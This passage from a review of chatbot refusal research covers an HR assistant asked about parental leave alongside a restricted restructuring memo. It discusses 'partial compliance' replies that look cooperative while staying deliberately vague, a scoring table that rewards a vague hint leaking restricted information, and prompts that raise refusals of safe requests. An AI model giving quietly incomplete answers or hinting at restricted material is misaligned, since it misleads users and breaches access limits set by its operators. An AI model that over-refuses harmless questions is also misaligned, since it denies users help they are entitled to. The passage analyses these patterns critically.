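| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal that refers the employee to HR | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Vague hint about the teams | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The vague hint scores highest because extra helpfulness can offset a minor violation in the formula. For access permissions, any use of the memo should score 0 for safety.

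The form of the refusal does carry over, with a short reason and somewhere else to turn. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is closer to the company's situation because its method is meant to preserve the refusal while adding an explanation and constructive alternatives. For permissions, the explanation still has to be uniform, because a specific one such as "I can't tell you because the memo is for the board" reveals that the memo exists and who it is for.

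### Do people prefer answers that hide the gap?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate chatbot replies, collecting 3,840 ratings. Each participant received a question and an innocent or malicious reason for asking it, then read a reply prepared in advance, which could be anything from a full answer to a flat refusal. People liked full answers best, whatever the reason for asking. Among the alternatives, they preferred what the study calls partial compliance, which lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

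Partial compliance, as the study defined it, is much closer to silent filtering than to answering the permitted part with a notice. The reply had to appear cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without stating that it was refusing anything. None of the replies in the study combined a full answer to one question with an open refusal of another, so this result does not support answering with a notice.

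Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study rated replies that explained a refusal somewhat higher than replies that offered an alternative, particularly on transparency. But they rated each reply immediately and didn't have to act on it. An employee who turns down a job because of an incomplete answer might rate the assistant highly that day and very differently later. All the participants were in the United States, and the researchers couldn't check whether they kept to their assigned roles.

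The study may be more useful as a warning that adjusting an assistant to maximize user ratings may reward the behaviour that Tallam's benchmark counts as unsafe.

### Leaving the choice to the system prompt

The easiest way to implement any of these responses is to describe it in the system prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each written at three levels of detail, including ones that told the model to refuse unsafe requests, ask for clarification or offer safe help.

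They separated two reasons why a model might refuse more unsafe requests. It might have become better at telling them from safe ones, or it might simply be refusing more of everything. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily.

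The kind of prompt affected c much more than d′. On average, c was 0.553 with prompts that encouraged answering and 0.302 with prompts that encouraged refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, switching from the first kind of prompt to the second would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily but did not significantly improve d′.

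Models often didn't give the kind of response they were prompted to give. Prompting for clarification raised the share of clarifying replies from 32.3% to 47.4%, while prompting for safe help raised the share of replies offering it only from 2.8% to 6.8%. The safe-help result is uncertain because a small language model initially sorted the replies. A person who checked 105 of the labels agreed with 68.6% of them, and most of the disagreements involved safe help. In the refusal analysis, Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each.

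These requests were harmful or harmless in themselves, so the results don't predict how an assistant would handle the leave question. They do suggest that a stricter prompt about the restructuring could make the assistant refuse more questions about leave without getting better at telling them apart from forbidden ones. For access permissions, a program can decide from the login instead of relying on the prompt, and insert the uniform notice as fixed text. The model then writes only the answer about parental leave.
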